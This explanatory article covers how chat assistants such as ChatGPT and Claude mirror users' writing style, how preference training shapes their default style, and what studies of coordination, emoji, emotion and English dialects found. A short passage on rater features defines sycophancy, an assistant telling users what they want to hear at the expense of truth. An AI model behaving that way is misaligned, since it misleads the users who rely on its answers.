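# How chat assistants match their users' writing style, and how preference data shapes the way they write

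## What style matching is and where an assistant's style comes from

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained to hold conversations. They often match the user's style, answering a casual question casually or using a few emoji when the user does. They also have writing habits that appear regardless of the user. People can easily mistake these habits for style matching, and vice versa.

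Suppose someone types "omg my bread came out flat again 😭 what am i doing wrong". One assistant answers, "nooo 😩 prob dead yeast, or your water was too hot. stir some yeast into warm water w a pinch of sugar and wait 10 mins. no foam = bin it". Another writes "The yeast may be inactive, or the water may have been too hot." under the heading "Possible causes", and "Stir some yeast into warm water with a pinch of sugar and wait ten minutes. If no foam forms, discard the yeast." under the heading "Recommended test". Both replies give the same two causes and the same test, but they differ in register, the variety of language suited to a situation, such as formal, casual or technical. The first reply matches the user's casual register, while the second is as formal as an appliance manual.

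We can't tell from a single reply whether the casual assistant matched its user. It may write "nooo 😩" to everybody, including someone who asks "Could you explain why my loaf failed to rise?" In that case the emoji is part of its default style, the style an assistant uses whoever is asking. Stylistic mirroring is a change in the assistant's style that follows the style of the particular user. To detect it, one has to ask the same question in different styles and check whether the style of the reply changes too. An assistant can have a default style and also mirror its users. If it put emoji in 30% of its replies to plain messages and in 50% of its replies to messages with emoji, the 30% would be default style and the extra 20 percentage points would be mirroring.

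Some parts of style are harder to notice than emoji and headings. In *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais (2011) define style as how people say things, as opposed to what they say, and much of it lies in function words, such as pronouns, articles, conjunctions and negations. They cite an estimate that these words make up 0.05% of the English vocabulary but 55% of the words people use. Most measures of style matching therefore count function words, which carry little information about the topic.

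### How people adjust to each other

Researchers studied such matching long before chatbots existed. In the 1970s the social psychologist Howard Giles and his colleagues began to develop what is now communication accommodation theory, which explains when and why people adjust their language to the person they are talking to, a behavior called linguistic accommodation. Gallois, Ogay and Giles (2005), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, describe its basic forms. A speaker may converge by becoming more like the other person, diverge by emphasizing the differences, or keep their original style whatever the other person does, which is called maintenance. People converge to win approval, since we tend to like those who resemble us, and to make themselves easier to understand. They diverge or keep their own style to signal membership of a group or to keep someone at a distance. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil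 and colleagues treat convergence as nonconscious, and Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, calls it largely unconscious, though Gallois and colleagues leave room for deliberate choices.

More convergence is not always better. Therapists sometimes avoid matching how much a patient talks, to get the patient to talk more, and nobody expects a doctor to sound like a patient. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025) ties the benefits, such as rapport and mutual understanding, to well-calibrated accommodation. People can also aim at the wrong target. In a 1982 study that Gallois and colleagues recount, lower-status speakers talked faster and in a more standard accent with higher-status partners, who slowed down and became less standard. Both groups were moving apart while believing they were converging. The lower-status speakers had adjusted to their stereotype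 of how important people talk. An assistant that used heavy slang with a user who wrote "lol" once would make a similar mistake.

How much of this applies to machines is debatable. Giles and Gardikiotis regard a machine's adaptation to its user as an essentially accommodative process, which seems a fair description. But people converge for reasons such as wanting approval, and an assistant need not want approval to write "nooo 😩". Its training could explain this in several more mundane ways.

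### The stages that set an assistant's style

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The result is called a pretrained model, and it only continues text. Style is part of what it has to predict. After ten lines of slangy chat, the eleventh will probably be slangy too, so a model that predicts well will produce slang there without any rater having to reward it. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, found that pretrained models generally match the style of a conversation more closely than the versions that developers have trained further to follow instructions.

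Post-training is all the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It usually begins with imitating example answers. OpenAI's May 2025 post about sycophancy in ChatGPT describes fine-tuning the pretrained model on "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". This makes the model more likely to write in the style of the examples. If the people who wrote them put headings over baking advice, the model becomes more likely to use headings, and if an older assistant wrote them, the new one picks up some of its habits. The model could also learn to mirror users at this stage, if the example answers were casual when the questions were casual.

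The next step is to compare answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which crowd-workers read more than one answer to the same message and label the one they prefer. Some developers also use judgements by AI models. For Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, humans judged helpfulness and AI models judged harmlessness. The records of these choices are called preference data, and they contain very little information about why a person chose an answer. Someone who picks the casual bread reply may have liked the emoji, the brevity or the absence of headings, and the record is the same in each case.

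Developers next train a reward model on the preference data, a second model whose job is to give any answer a score. (Sharma and colleagues call it a preference model.) The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

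where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Say the casual bread reply scores 1.4 and the formal one 1.0. The difference is 0.4, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 0.60, so the casual reply should win about 60 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, and scores of 101.4 and 101.0 would lead to the same prediction.

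In training, developers do this calculation in reverse. They start with the recorded choices and adjust the reward model until the probabilities predicted from its scores fit those choices as closely as possible. If 60 of 100 raters picked the casual reply, the best-fitting difference in scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40, again about 0.4.

A score can combine many small preferences, and Sharma and colleagues estimated them separately. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic preference dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was friendlier or more concise. Each feature counted +1, −1 or 0, depending on which answer had more of it. The researchers then fitted a weight to each feature and put the weighted sum through the same logistic function. This predicted 71.3% of the choices not used in the fitting, about as good as a reward model with 52 billion parameters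 trained on the same data (roughly 72%). No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. In Bradley-Terry terms, going from 50% to 56% takes a score difference of about 0.24. That is a slight preference, but later optimisation can exaggerate it beyond what the raters showed.

That optimisation is usually reinforcement learning. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can reflect more than human taste, since OpenAI describes using reward signals from a variety of sources. An alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the assistant on the preference pairs themselves, using the same Bradley-Terry formula but no separate reward model. An answer's score is then a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, which is the answer's probability under the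 model being trained divided by its probability under the starting model. If a rater chose the casual reply, training has to raise that reply's ratio relative to the formal one's to fit the choice. Both methods turn style preferences in the data into changes in what the assistant tends to write.

The last influence is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. The developer can use it to request formal English or a chatty tone, or to have the assistant follow the user's lead. This involves no training, so a bank and a homework app can run the same model and get quite different prose. Users generally don't see the system prompt, so they can't easily tell whether a casual reply came from training or from instructions.

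### Liking emoji and liking a match

A rater who picks the casual bread reply may like emoji in every reply, or only in replies to users who write with emoji. Training on the first preference gives the assistant a default style, while training on the second leads it to mirror the user. A reward model can represent either preference because it scores a reply together with the message it answers.

The difference is easy to write down. Take two replies that are identical except that one has emoji, and let g be the score of the emoji reply minus the score of the plain one. Then

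g = d + m × u

where u is +1 if the user's message has emoji and −1 if it doesn't. The number d is the taste for emoji in general, and m is the taste for a match. Here is how often two imaginary raters would choose the emoji reply under the Bradley-Terry formula:

| User's message | Rater who always likes emoji (d = 0.4, m = 0) | Rater who likes a match (d = 0, m = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| With emoji | 60% | 60% |
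| Without emoji | 60% | 40% |

If every user in the dataset writes with emoji, the two raters are indistinguishable. Pooling the data can also mislead. If four in five messages contain emoji, the rater who likes a match will choose the emoji reply 56% of the time overall, which looks like a mild fondness for emoji. If half the messages contain emoji, the same rater will choose it 50% of the time and seem not to care. Evidence about mirroring therefore has to come from choices broken down by how the user wrote, not from the overall win rate of emoji replies. The same problem can arise in reward models. A model trained on few plain messages may give the emoji bonus to every user, which would turn a taste for matching into a default style. Real raters presumably have some d and some m.

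The feature list that Sharma and colleagues used includes this distinction. One question was which answer better matched the human's writing style, for instance in detail, word choice and structure. Others were which answer was friendlier, more structured or more concise, which can be judged without knowing the user's own style. Agreement with the user's beliefs was a separate feature. It is relevant to sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good judgement. An assistant can match a user's style without agreeing with them. For example, if the baker blames the salt, the assistant can reply "nah it's not the salt 😅", which matches the baker's register but contradicts the claim.

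Another complication is that the rater may not be the person the reply addresses. In accommodation theory, convergence appeals mainly to the person being addressed. In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues had crowd-workers judge replies to misconceptions that the workers themselves had not voiced. Such raters can reward emoji because they like emoji, or decide that a reply suits the message, but they can't report how it feels to be answered in their own style. This may partly explain why the evidence that raters reward matching is weaker than the evidence that they reward certain styles whoever is asking.

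## How closely assistants follow their users' wording

Researchers disagree about how closely chat assistants match their users' style in real conversations. Some conclude that ChatGPT follows its users' wording far more than people follow each other's, while others find that it matches its users less than people usually match each other. Both groups studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in conversations from the same public collection, so their results probably differ because they defined matching differently and compared it with different baselines.

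### Two ways to measure matching

The older measure is style similarity, which researchers usually call language style matching. It compares how often two people use some type of word. If that type makes up a% of one person's words and b% of the other's, their similarity is

1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Say pronouns make up 8% of a user's words and 6% of the assistant's. The difference is 2 and the sum is 14, so the similarity is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. The similarity is 1 when the rates are equal and 0 when only one of the two uses that type of word. Researchers then average the scores for several types of function words.

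The other measure is coordination. It ignores how many times a feature appears in a message and only records whether it appears at all. Coordination is

P(reply has the feature, given that the user's message had it) − P(reply has the feature)

If 51% of replies to messages with a negation also contain one, but only 30% of all replies do, coordination is 0.51 − 0.30 = 0.21. A score of zero means the assistant uses negations equally often whether or not the user does, and a negative score means it uses them less often when the user does.

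An assistant that never adapts to its users can still score high on similarity if its default style happens to resemble theirs. For example, an assistant might use pronouns for 6% of its words and include at least one in 90% of its replies, whoever it is talking to. With three users whose pronoun rates are 8%, 6% and 5%, its similarities would be 0.86, 1 and 0.91, an average of 0.92, but its coordination would be 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.

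An assistant can also adapt a lot to its users and still write very differently from them. Suppose pronouns are 4% of one user's words and 12% of another's, and the assistant uses 2% with the first and 4% with the second. It doubles its pronoun rate for the user who uses more of them, but the similarities are only 0.67 and 0.50. Coordination is therefore a better measure of stylistic mirroring than similarity, although it also has problems.

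### ChatGPT in eight languages

Blevins makes the largest claims for matching, having measured coordination in WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. The sample had up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages (English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Chinese and Turkish), and each conversation had two to ten exchanges. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, both now old.

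Blevins measured how far ChatGPT followed its users and how far they followed it, using function words and the 100 most frequent suitable nouns in each language. For comparison, there were two sets of English conversations between people. DailyDialog contains everyday dialogues for language learners, and the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus contains chats in which volunteers help people with the Ubuntu operating system. The English results were as follows:

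| Feature | ChatGPT following users | Users following ChatGPT | DailyDialog speakers | Ubuntu helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | .442 | .141 | .132 | .103 |
| Function words, average | .068 | .035 | .036 | .020 |
| Negations | .213 | .081 | −.005 | .011 |
| Personal pronouns | .086 | .048 | .028 | .019 |
| Quantifiers (such as "many") | .067 | .033 | .084 | .040 |
| Adverbs | .063 | .032 | .039 | .016 |
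| Impersonal pronouns | .051 | .031 | .048 | .021 |
| Articles | .041 | .028 | .046 | .025 |
| Conjunctions | .035 | .021 | .038 | .024 |
| Auxiliary verbs | .033 | .022 | .015 | .013 |
| Prepositions | .022 | .018 | .030 | .019 |

ChatGPT followed its users about twice as much as they followed it on function words, and about three times as much on nouns. The users followed ChatGPT roughly as much as people followed each other. Blevins concludes that ChatGPT overconverges, meaning it converges more than people do in comparable conversations, and that its users treat it much as they would another person.

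Negation accounts for about a third of ChatGPT's total convergence across the nine types of function words. Without negation, ChatGPT's average falls to .050, compared with .041 for DailyDialog and .022 for the Ubuntu helpers. DailyDialog speakers followed each other more than ChatGPT followed its users on quantifiers, articles, conjunctions and prepositions. ChatGPT still seems to overconverge compared with the Ubuntu helpers, but compared with DailyDialog, the function-word evidence for overconvergence comes from negations, personal pronouns, adverbs and auxiliary verbs.

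The gap between ChatGPT and its users appears in all eight languages. For function words, ChatGPT's average score ranges from .048 in Portuguese to .135 in Italian, while its users' average ranges from .016 in Chinese to .052 in Italian. The Italian averages are a bit misleading because they cover only five types of words, one of which (quantifiers) has a score of .337. For nouns, ChatGPT scores between .360 in Turkish and .590 in Chinese, more than three times its users' score in every language. Both human comparisons are in English, so the results don't show whether ChatGPT converges more than two people would in the other seven languages.

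Blevins found no consistent trend towards assistants matching a user's style more closely as they see more of it. The 32 tests for a linear trend covered each language, each side of the conversation and both types of words. Ten were statistically significant, some showing a rise in convergence and others a fall. Convergence on function words rose in Russian, for both ChatGPT and users, and fell in Portuguese. The largest change was a sharp fall in how closely ChatGPT followed nouns in Chinese. Even when convergence stays constant, someone who follows their partner a little in every turn may gradually come to sound like them.

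### What long replies do to the scores

Coordination depends on how common the feature is, which makes comparisons between ChatGPT and its users tricky. Let q be the share of messages that contain a negation. Let p₁ be the chance that the reply contains one when the message does, and p₀ the chance when it doesn't. The overall chance is q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀. Subtracting that from p₁ leaves

coordination = (1 − q) × (p₁ − p₀)

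The second factor, p₁ − p₀, is the effect of the other person's negation, and multiplying by the first factor shrinks it. In the earlier example, suppose 40% of messages contain a negation. Replies to messages without one then contain a negation 16% of the time, and the score is 0.6 × (0.51 − 0.16) = 0.21. If 90% of messages contained a negation, the same 35-point effect would give a score of only 0.035.

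ChatGPT writes much longer messages than its users do, and a long message is more likely to contain at least one negation, article or preposition. When the calculation runs from ChatGPT to the user, q is therefore high and the user's score is low. When it runs the other way, q is lower and ChatGPT gets a higher score for an effect of the same size. Length also gives the assistant more chances to repeat a word. For GPT-4o conversations from a later version of WildChat, *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) reports a median of 18 tokens (words or pieces of words) per user message and 271 per reply.

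The comparison with people has the same problem. Blevins's counts give about 430 tokens per exchange in the English WildChat sample, against about 40 in the Ubuntu chats and 28 in DailyDialog. Judging from the formula, length inflates the gap, but the size of the effect is unknown. Cutting the replies to the length of the messages and recalculating would show whether it does and by how much.

### Whether repeated nouns are a matter of style

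The noun result is the most dramatic one, and I think the easiest to overinterpret.

ChatGPT repeats some of its users' words simply because it is staying on topic. A competent answer to a question about a file will almost always include the word "file", whatever its style.

Blevins tried to deal with this by keeping only nouns with at least one synonym in WordNet, a lexical database, so that each noun would represent a choice of words. The filter doesn't remove much of the topic's influence. The English list includes "file", "code", "function", "error" and "energy". All of these have synonyms in some sense, but a programmer who asks why a function returns an error would be puzzled by an answer that used other words for "function" and "error". The Chinese list includes the words for diabetes, coupon and buzzer, and Chinese has the highest noun score of the eight languages. Russian and Turkish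 had no synonym filter. The Russian score (.542) is the second highest and the Turkish score is the lowest, so the filter doesn't seem to make a consistent difference.

People also repeat topic words, yet the Ubuntu helpers scored only .103, which somewhat supports Blevins's reading. But a helper who types "try reinstalling it" stays on topic without using a noun, while a reply of several hundred words will probably name the thing under discussion. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from assistants adopting the user's vocabulary and how much from their writing longer answers.

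Negation has the same problem to a lesser degree. Someone who writes "my bread isn't rising" is reporting a failure, and the explanation may well be that the yeast isn't active. The "isn't" in the answer comes at least partly from the subject of the question.

A better test would check whether an assistant picks up the user's choice between interchangeable words, such as "loaf" and "bread". Researchers can get close to this with a reference game, in which one player describes an image so that a partner can pick it out. The images have no standard names, so the players have to settle on some. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs in such a game. Pairs of people and pairs of models formed shared conventions, but mixed pairs did not. This makes it less likely that the high noun score reflects an unusual ability to adopt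 a partner's vocabulary.

### The same chats by the other measure

Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, used style similarity and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They averaged the similarity over eight types of function words, in English conversations with at least two exchanges and at least twenty words in every message. In 29,037 WildChat conversations, the average was 68.2% for GPT-4 and 68.5% for GPT-3.5. In 23,411 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, model averages ranged from 62.9% for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to 71.6% for Claude 2, though only 59 conversations with Claude 2 qualified.

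Durandard and colleagues cite a usual range of 83% to 94% for human conversations, which would put all these models well below people. The range comes from guidance for LIWC-22, the word-counting program they used, and not from human chats of the same type. They caution that scores depend on the medium, the relationship and the situation. Asking a chatbot to debug a script differs a lot from chatting with a friend, and nobody knows what two people would score if one typed short requests and the other replied with several paragraphs.

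Durandard and colleagues also ran a more controlled test in which models continued 571 excerpts from novels. The average similarity between excerpt and continuation ranged from 77.2% to 81.6%, depending on the model. This is towards the bottom of the human range, which the same guidance puts at 75% to 88% for texts that aren't conversations. Larger models did no better than smaller ones in the real conversations and tended to do slightly worse in the novel test. They suggest that larger assistants may have a stronger style of their own, which leaves them less room to adapt.

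They also tried to raise the scores of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Across 300 prompts, its average rose from 64.4% to 67.2% when they explained the similarity formula in the prompt and told it to score as high as possible, and to 66.7% when they told it to be empathetic and focused on others. Adjusting its word probabilities as it wrote, to favor types of words it was underusing, raised the average to 71.1%. On the WildChat prompts alone, this method raised the score only from 56.4% to 61.1%, which is more than 20 points below the 83% baseline. That baseline may be unrealistic for this kind of exchange, or the method may just be weak, though it did reach 85.3% on the novels.

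### Why the two results conflict

Differences in models explain very little of the conflict between the two studies, because both covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in WildChat. Their samples differed because Durandard and colleagues dropped conversations with very short messages, but their formulas and human comparisons differed much more.

Coordination and similarity can rate the same use of negation very differently. Negation had the highest coordination of any type of function word in Blevins's English results, and usually the lowest similarity in those of Durandard and colleagues. If a 20-word message contains one negation and a 200-word reply contains two, negations make up 5% of the user's words and 1% of the assistant's, for a similarity of only 0.33. Coordination treats this as a perfect match because both the message and the reply contain a negation. Durandard and colleagues note that similarity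 is especially sensitive to small differences when a type of word is rare, as negations are.

The most likely explanation for both results is that ChatGPT's default style is quite far from its typical user's, which lowers its similarity, but it still shifts a little towards each user, which raises its coordination. This is an interpretation, because neither study calculated both measures on the same replies. It also doesn't establish that ChatGPT shifts more than a person would, given the problems with length and topic.

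### Comparing users with strangers

Chen and colleagues measured similarity in a way that removes the effect of the assistant's default style. In 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, they compared the mix of ten types of function words in each reply with the mix in the user's preceding message. They then compared the same reply with a message from a random user in another conversation. An assistant that wrote the same way to everybody would, on average, resemble strangers as much as its own users. If an assistant's replies instead scored 0.62 with its own users and 0.55 with strangers, the difference of 0.07 would be specific to the conversation.

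The actual difference was .068 for GPT-4o and .037 for its users. Blevins also got .068 for ChatGPT's function words, but on a different scale, so the match is a coincidence. Both studies found that the assistant follows the user more than the user follows the assistant.

GPT-4o's matching was strongest in its first reply, where the difference was .171. The difference then settled at .068, with no significant change over the next ten turns. Durandard and colleagues also found that similarity fell from the first exchange to the second and then stayed about level. So the assistant doesn't seem to learn a user's style gradually. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first reply responds strongly to the opening message, perhaps with help from system prompts or memory settings that aren't visible in the data. Another possible explanation is that people often open with a long text for the assistant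 to rewrite or continue, and a rewritten email will resemble the original.

The strangers in this comparison were usually talking about something else, so shared topic may still explain part of the effect. Chen and colleagues found the effect concentrated in articles and prepositions, which they regard as related to topic. Their breakdown by type of conversation, given only for the users' side, shows a difference of about .055 in conversations about coding or factual questions, .061 in creative writing and only .018 in mixed conversations, which made up the large remainder. Function words evidently still reflect the topic to some extent, though less than nouns do.

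Unlike GPT-4o, users became more similar in style to their partner as the conversation went on. The change was small (about .004 per turn), and similarity rose in only 50.2% of conversations. The change came from "I" and "you" words. Users referred to themselves less over time, which moved them towards GPT-4o's style. Callers in a set of human telephone conversations also referred to themselves less over time, so part of the apparent convergence may be what people do in any long conversation.

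The telephone calls also make it harder to define a human baseline. They came from Switchboard, a collection of calls between strangers on assigned topics, and the callers resembled their own partner *less* than they resembled random callers, by .031. Chen and colleagues think this may be because people take on different roles, with one telling a story while the other says "uh-huh". Speech differs from writing, and the average turn had only 18 tokens, so this figure isn't a fair standard for ChatGPT. Still, people converged in DailyDialog and diverged in Switchboard, so whether an assistant "overconverges" depends partly on which human conversations it is compared with.

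### China, Hong Kong and other countries

*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* covers 148,484 conversations between people and AI systems in mainland China and Hong Kong. It reports semantic convergence of about 77% and linguistic divergence of about 57%, meaning that the two sides usually became more alike in meaning but often less alike in wording. How closely the conversation stuck to its topic also affected convergence.

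This resembles the WildChat results for Chinese, where ChatGPT's noun score was the highest of any language and its function-word score was the second lowest. The 57% may also conflict less with the other studies than it seems to. If it is the share of conversations in which the two styles drifted apart, it is not far from the roughly 50% of GPT-4o conversations in which users failed to become more similar to the assistant. An assistant can follow its user from the first reply onwards and still drift away slightly later. A percentage of conversations also can't be compared with a coordination score of .068, because the percentage measures how often something happens and the score measures its size.

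Chang and Wang (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Between Large Language Models and Users Across Cultures*, looked for differences between countries in 8,011 conversations from the PRISM dataset, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. In countries with high "power distance", where people tend to accept hierarchy, users' wording was more similar to the assistant's, particularly in expressions of obligation such as "must" and "have to". Chang and Wang take this as a sign that assistants adapt to a more formal way of talking, but the similarity could equally arise if these users already wrote more like the assistant's default style.

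To find out who was following whom, the researchers tested whether one side's earlier wording helped predict the other's later wording. Assistants adapted more often than users did, which agrees with the findings of Blevins and of Chen and colleagues. The differences between cultures were modest. Assistants adapted in 72% of cases with users from the most individualist countries and in 64% with users from the least individualist, while users adapted in 31% of cases in the countries with the lowest power distance and in 25% in those with the highest.

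Chang and Wang also report that 59% of 98 measures showed stronger convergence as conversations went on. This is weak evidence that assistants get closer to their users over time, because the test compared the trend in each measure with the overall trend. Some measures will always be above the overall trend, even if similarity isn't rising at all, so the result is compatible with the flat trends elsewhere.

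### Education level, and newer models

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) studied a more recent assistant and a broader feature than function words. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, they found that the education level of Claude's responses tends to match that of the user's input. The sample consisted of a million conversations from the Claude app and a million transcripts from its programming interface, all from November 2025 and mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic, 2026). Claude itself estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each prompt and response. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes the report as finding a "very high correlation between human and AI education".

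A correlation between the reading levels of prompts and responses rules out an assistant that writes at one level for everybody, but it doesn't show that the two levels are equal. If prompts at 8, 12 and 16 years of schooling got responses at 10, 14 and 18, the correlation would be perfect, and every response would be two years too hard.

The topic could again explain the similarity, and it is probably a stronger explanation here than it was for function words. A question about tensor calculus needs an answer that most 12-year-olds couldn't follow, however casually the user asks it. Using the same model to rate both the prompt and the response may also make the ratings more similar, if an advanced prompt makes the response look more advanced. Isolating the effect of style would require asking Claude the same question in simple and in academic language, then having a separate judge rate the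 responses.

None of these studies of real conversations gives a coordination score for a model released in 2026. The newest model any of them identifies is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The WildChat results come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the PRISM and LMSYS results come from models of roughly Claude 2's generation or older. Newer assistants could well behave differently, partly because some now remember earlier conversations and so have far more of a user's writing to follow than a single opening message.

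## Emoji, slang and dialect

People notice emoji and words like "ain't" more readily than function words such as prepositions, but the evidence on whether assistants match these more visible markers is weaker. ChatGPT uses a lot of emoji and can write casually, but the available counts don't establish that either comes from matching its users. The evidence on dialect is clearer, at least for older models, which answered most varieties of English in something close to standard American.

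### Counting emoji

Psychologists have tested whether people mirror each other's emoji. In *Smile back at me, but only once*, 242 participants replied to invented text messages and used more emoji when the messages contained more. Researchers could run the same test on an assistant by sending it the same messages.

The best-known figures on ChatGPT's emoji use come from a Washington Post analysis of over 300,000 ChatGPT messages from June 2024 to July 2025, described in RTÉ's *How to detect text which has been written by ChatGPT*. In that analysis, 70% of the messages contained an emoji, and about a third had a check mark (✅). These figures don't show whether ChatGPT mirrors its users.

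Still, a rate this high suggests that much of the habit is default style. Suppose one user message in ten contained an emoji (an invented figure). Even if every one of those messages got an emoji back, at least 60 of every 70 emoji replies would go to people who hadn't used any. The check mark also suggests a default style. Ace Linguist's *The Stylistics of ChatGPT* (2025), a linguist's blog post, mentions ChatGPT's habit of putting emoji in front of the headings in its lists. An emoji there works like a bullet point and has little to do with the user's mood.

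*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, the study of conversations in mainland China and Hong Kong, lists emoji among the features that shape convergence. But it measures convergence in language and meaning, and an assistant could match an emoji user's wording closely without using emoji.

### Casual in its own way

In one suggestive anecdote, Ace Linguist sent ChatGPT a complaint about one of its verbal tics, written almost all in lower case and with no emoji. The reply opened with a crying emoji and "Busted again", then went on in ordinary sentences with standard capitals. ChatGPT had apparently noticed that the message was informal, but it used informal markers of its own rather than copying the lower case or the absence of emoji.

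The blogger also finds that ChatGPT favors certain words when it is being casual, such as "gremlin" and "chaos", which seem to come from the social network Tumblr. If so, the assistant may have a few ready-made registers and choose one based on the user's message. That would still be stylistic mirroring, since a formal message would get a different reply, but it would be crude, because two users with quite different slang would get the same casual words. One exchange can't show how common this is, and the account's earlier conversations or settings may have affected the reply.

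Studies of emotional tone show a similar mixture of matching and default style. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) compared the dominant emotion in users' messages with that in the chatbot's next reply and found a highly significant association (χ² = 15,901). When an emotion spiked in a user's message, the chatbot's score for that emotion also rose. Because χ² grows with the number of messages, this is good evidence that the association exists, but not that it is strong. Some of the association must also come from the subject, since it is hard to reply to news of a death without using sad words.

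*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B, gave mostly neutral replies when they had no system prompt. They rarely expressed anger, even to angry users, but almost all of their angry replies were to users who were angry too. The one-line system prompt "You are very emotional" made the replies much more sympathetic, while telling the models to stay calm changed little, presumably because they were calm already.

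### Ten varieties of English

Dialect is harder to match because it has its own grammar, which a model can't reproduce just by dropping capital letters. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages on everyday subjects in each of ten varieties of English. For each variety, they chose ten distinctive features of vocabulary or grammar, and two reviewers counted these features in the messages and the replies.

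| Variety | Share kept | Features in messages | Features in replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% | 295 | 230 |
| Standard British | 72% | 291 | 210 |
| Indian | 16% | 73 | 12 |
| Nigerian | 13% | 44 | 5.5 |
| Kenyan | 10% | 90 | 9 |
| Irish | 4% | 26 | 1 |
| African American | 3% | 63 | 2 |
| Scottish | 3% | 37 | 1 |
| Singaporean | 3% | 40 | 1 |
| Jamaican | 2% | 51 | 1 |

(The half comes from averaging the two reviewers' counts.)

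ChatGPT writes standard American English by default and would use its features whatever the user wrote, so the 78% for that dialect does not show strong matching. The British figure is high for the same reason. Nine of the ten British features appeared in at least one reply, but eight of those nine are also grammatical in American English.

Spelling gives a cleaner test, because British and American spellings differ while the grammar is mostly shared. Distinctively British spelling appeared in 45% of the British messages but only about 5% of GPT-3.5's replies, while American spelling appeared in 4% of the messages and about 33% of the replies. With Indian English, American spelling appeared in none of the messages but 36% of the replies. The model didn't match its users' spelling, even though spelling seems to be among the easiest things to match. Asking for a particular variety of English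 may not help much either. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) recounts one researcher's experience that ChatGPT often reverted to American norms after he asked for standard British English.

GPT-3.5's replies to the other eight varieties kept mostly vocabulary. When a Kenyan writer mentioned "nyawa-choma", the reply changed the spelling to "nyama choma" and listed the dish among the pleasures of life. The replies kept less of the Kenyan grammar. Nineteen of the Kenyan messages left out an article where American English needs one, but only one reply did. A reply that repeats the name of a dish may just be staying on topic, as with the repeated nouns in WildChat, so even these small percentages probably overstate how much of the dialect GPT-3.5 adopted.

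The study has no human baseline, and I doubt that people would score very high. A Londoner who gets a letter from a friend in Kingston doesn't usually reply in Jamaican English. The low scores show that GPT-3.5 rarely converged on a user's dialect, but not that it converged less than a person from elsewhere would.

### When the assistant tries

Fleisig and colleagues then asked native speakers of each variety to rate replies on five-point scales. Even when GPT-3.5 made no attempt at imitation, the speakers rated its replies to the eight less prestigious varieties as 19% more stereotyping, 25% more demeaning and 15% more condescending than its replies to standard American and British English. An assistant can therefore offend someone even when it writes in standard English.

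Telling GPT-3.5 to match the style and tone of the message raised ratings for stereotyping by 9% and lowered ratings for comprehension of the message by 6% across all ten varieties. The replies also became 14% less formal, which some people may welcome. With the same instruction, GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on comprehension (by 10%), warmth and friendliness (both by 6%), but also on stereotyping (by 18%). The rise in stereotyping was largest for the two standard varieties, at 39%, which suggests that GPT-4 exaggerated whatever style it was given. Since the speakers didn't rate any GPT-4 replies written without the instruction, we can't tell how much of the change came from imitating and how much from switching models.

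The speakers' comments varied. One Nigerian was glad that ChatGPT was "responding like people like me", while another felt a bit stereotyped. A speaker of African American English was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing it, and a Singaporean called one reply's "super exaggerated Singlish" slightly cringeworthy. These people were judging replies to other people's letters. Most of the survey platform's users also lived in Europe or North America, so speakers in Lagos or Singapore might react differently.

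A model can get a dialect wrong without exaggerating it. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared text from three models with 272 interviews of native speakers and about 110,000 tweets. They counted seven grammatical features, such as "ain't" and the habitual "be". "He be doing too much" means that he is always doing too much, so a model that simply replaced "is" with "be" would misuse it in sentences that don't describe a habit.

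In the interviews, people used "ain't" in 85 of every 10,000 sentences. Gemma 2 27B, playing an African American interviewee, used it in 254, and Llama 3 8B in 159. GPT-4o-mini used it about seven times in nearly 98,000 sentences. All three models used the habitual "be" less than half as often as people did. The "ain't" figures are more reliable, because the software that detected it made no errors on a hand-checked sample. The software was right 99% of the time for the habitual "be", but a 1% error rate could produce 100 mistakes in every 10,000 sentences, and people used the feature in only 30 of every 10,000.

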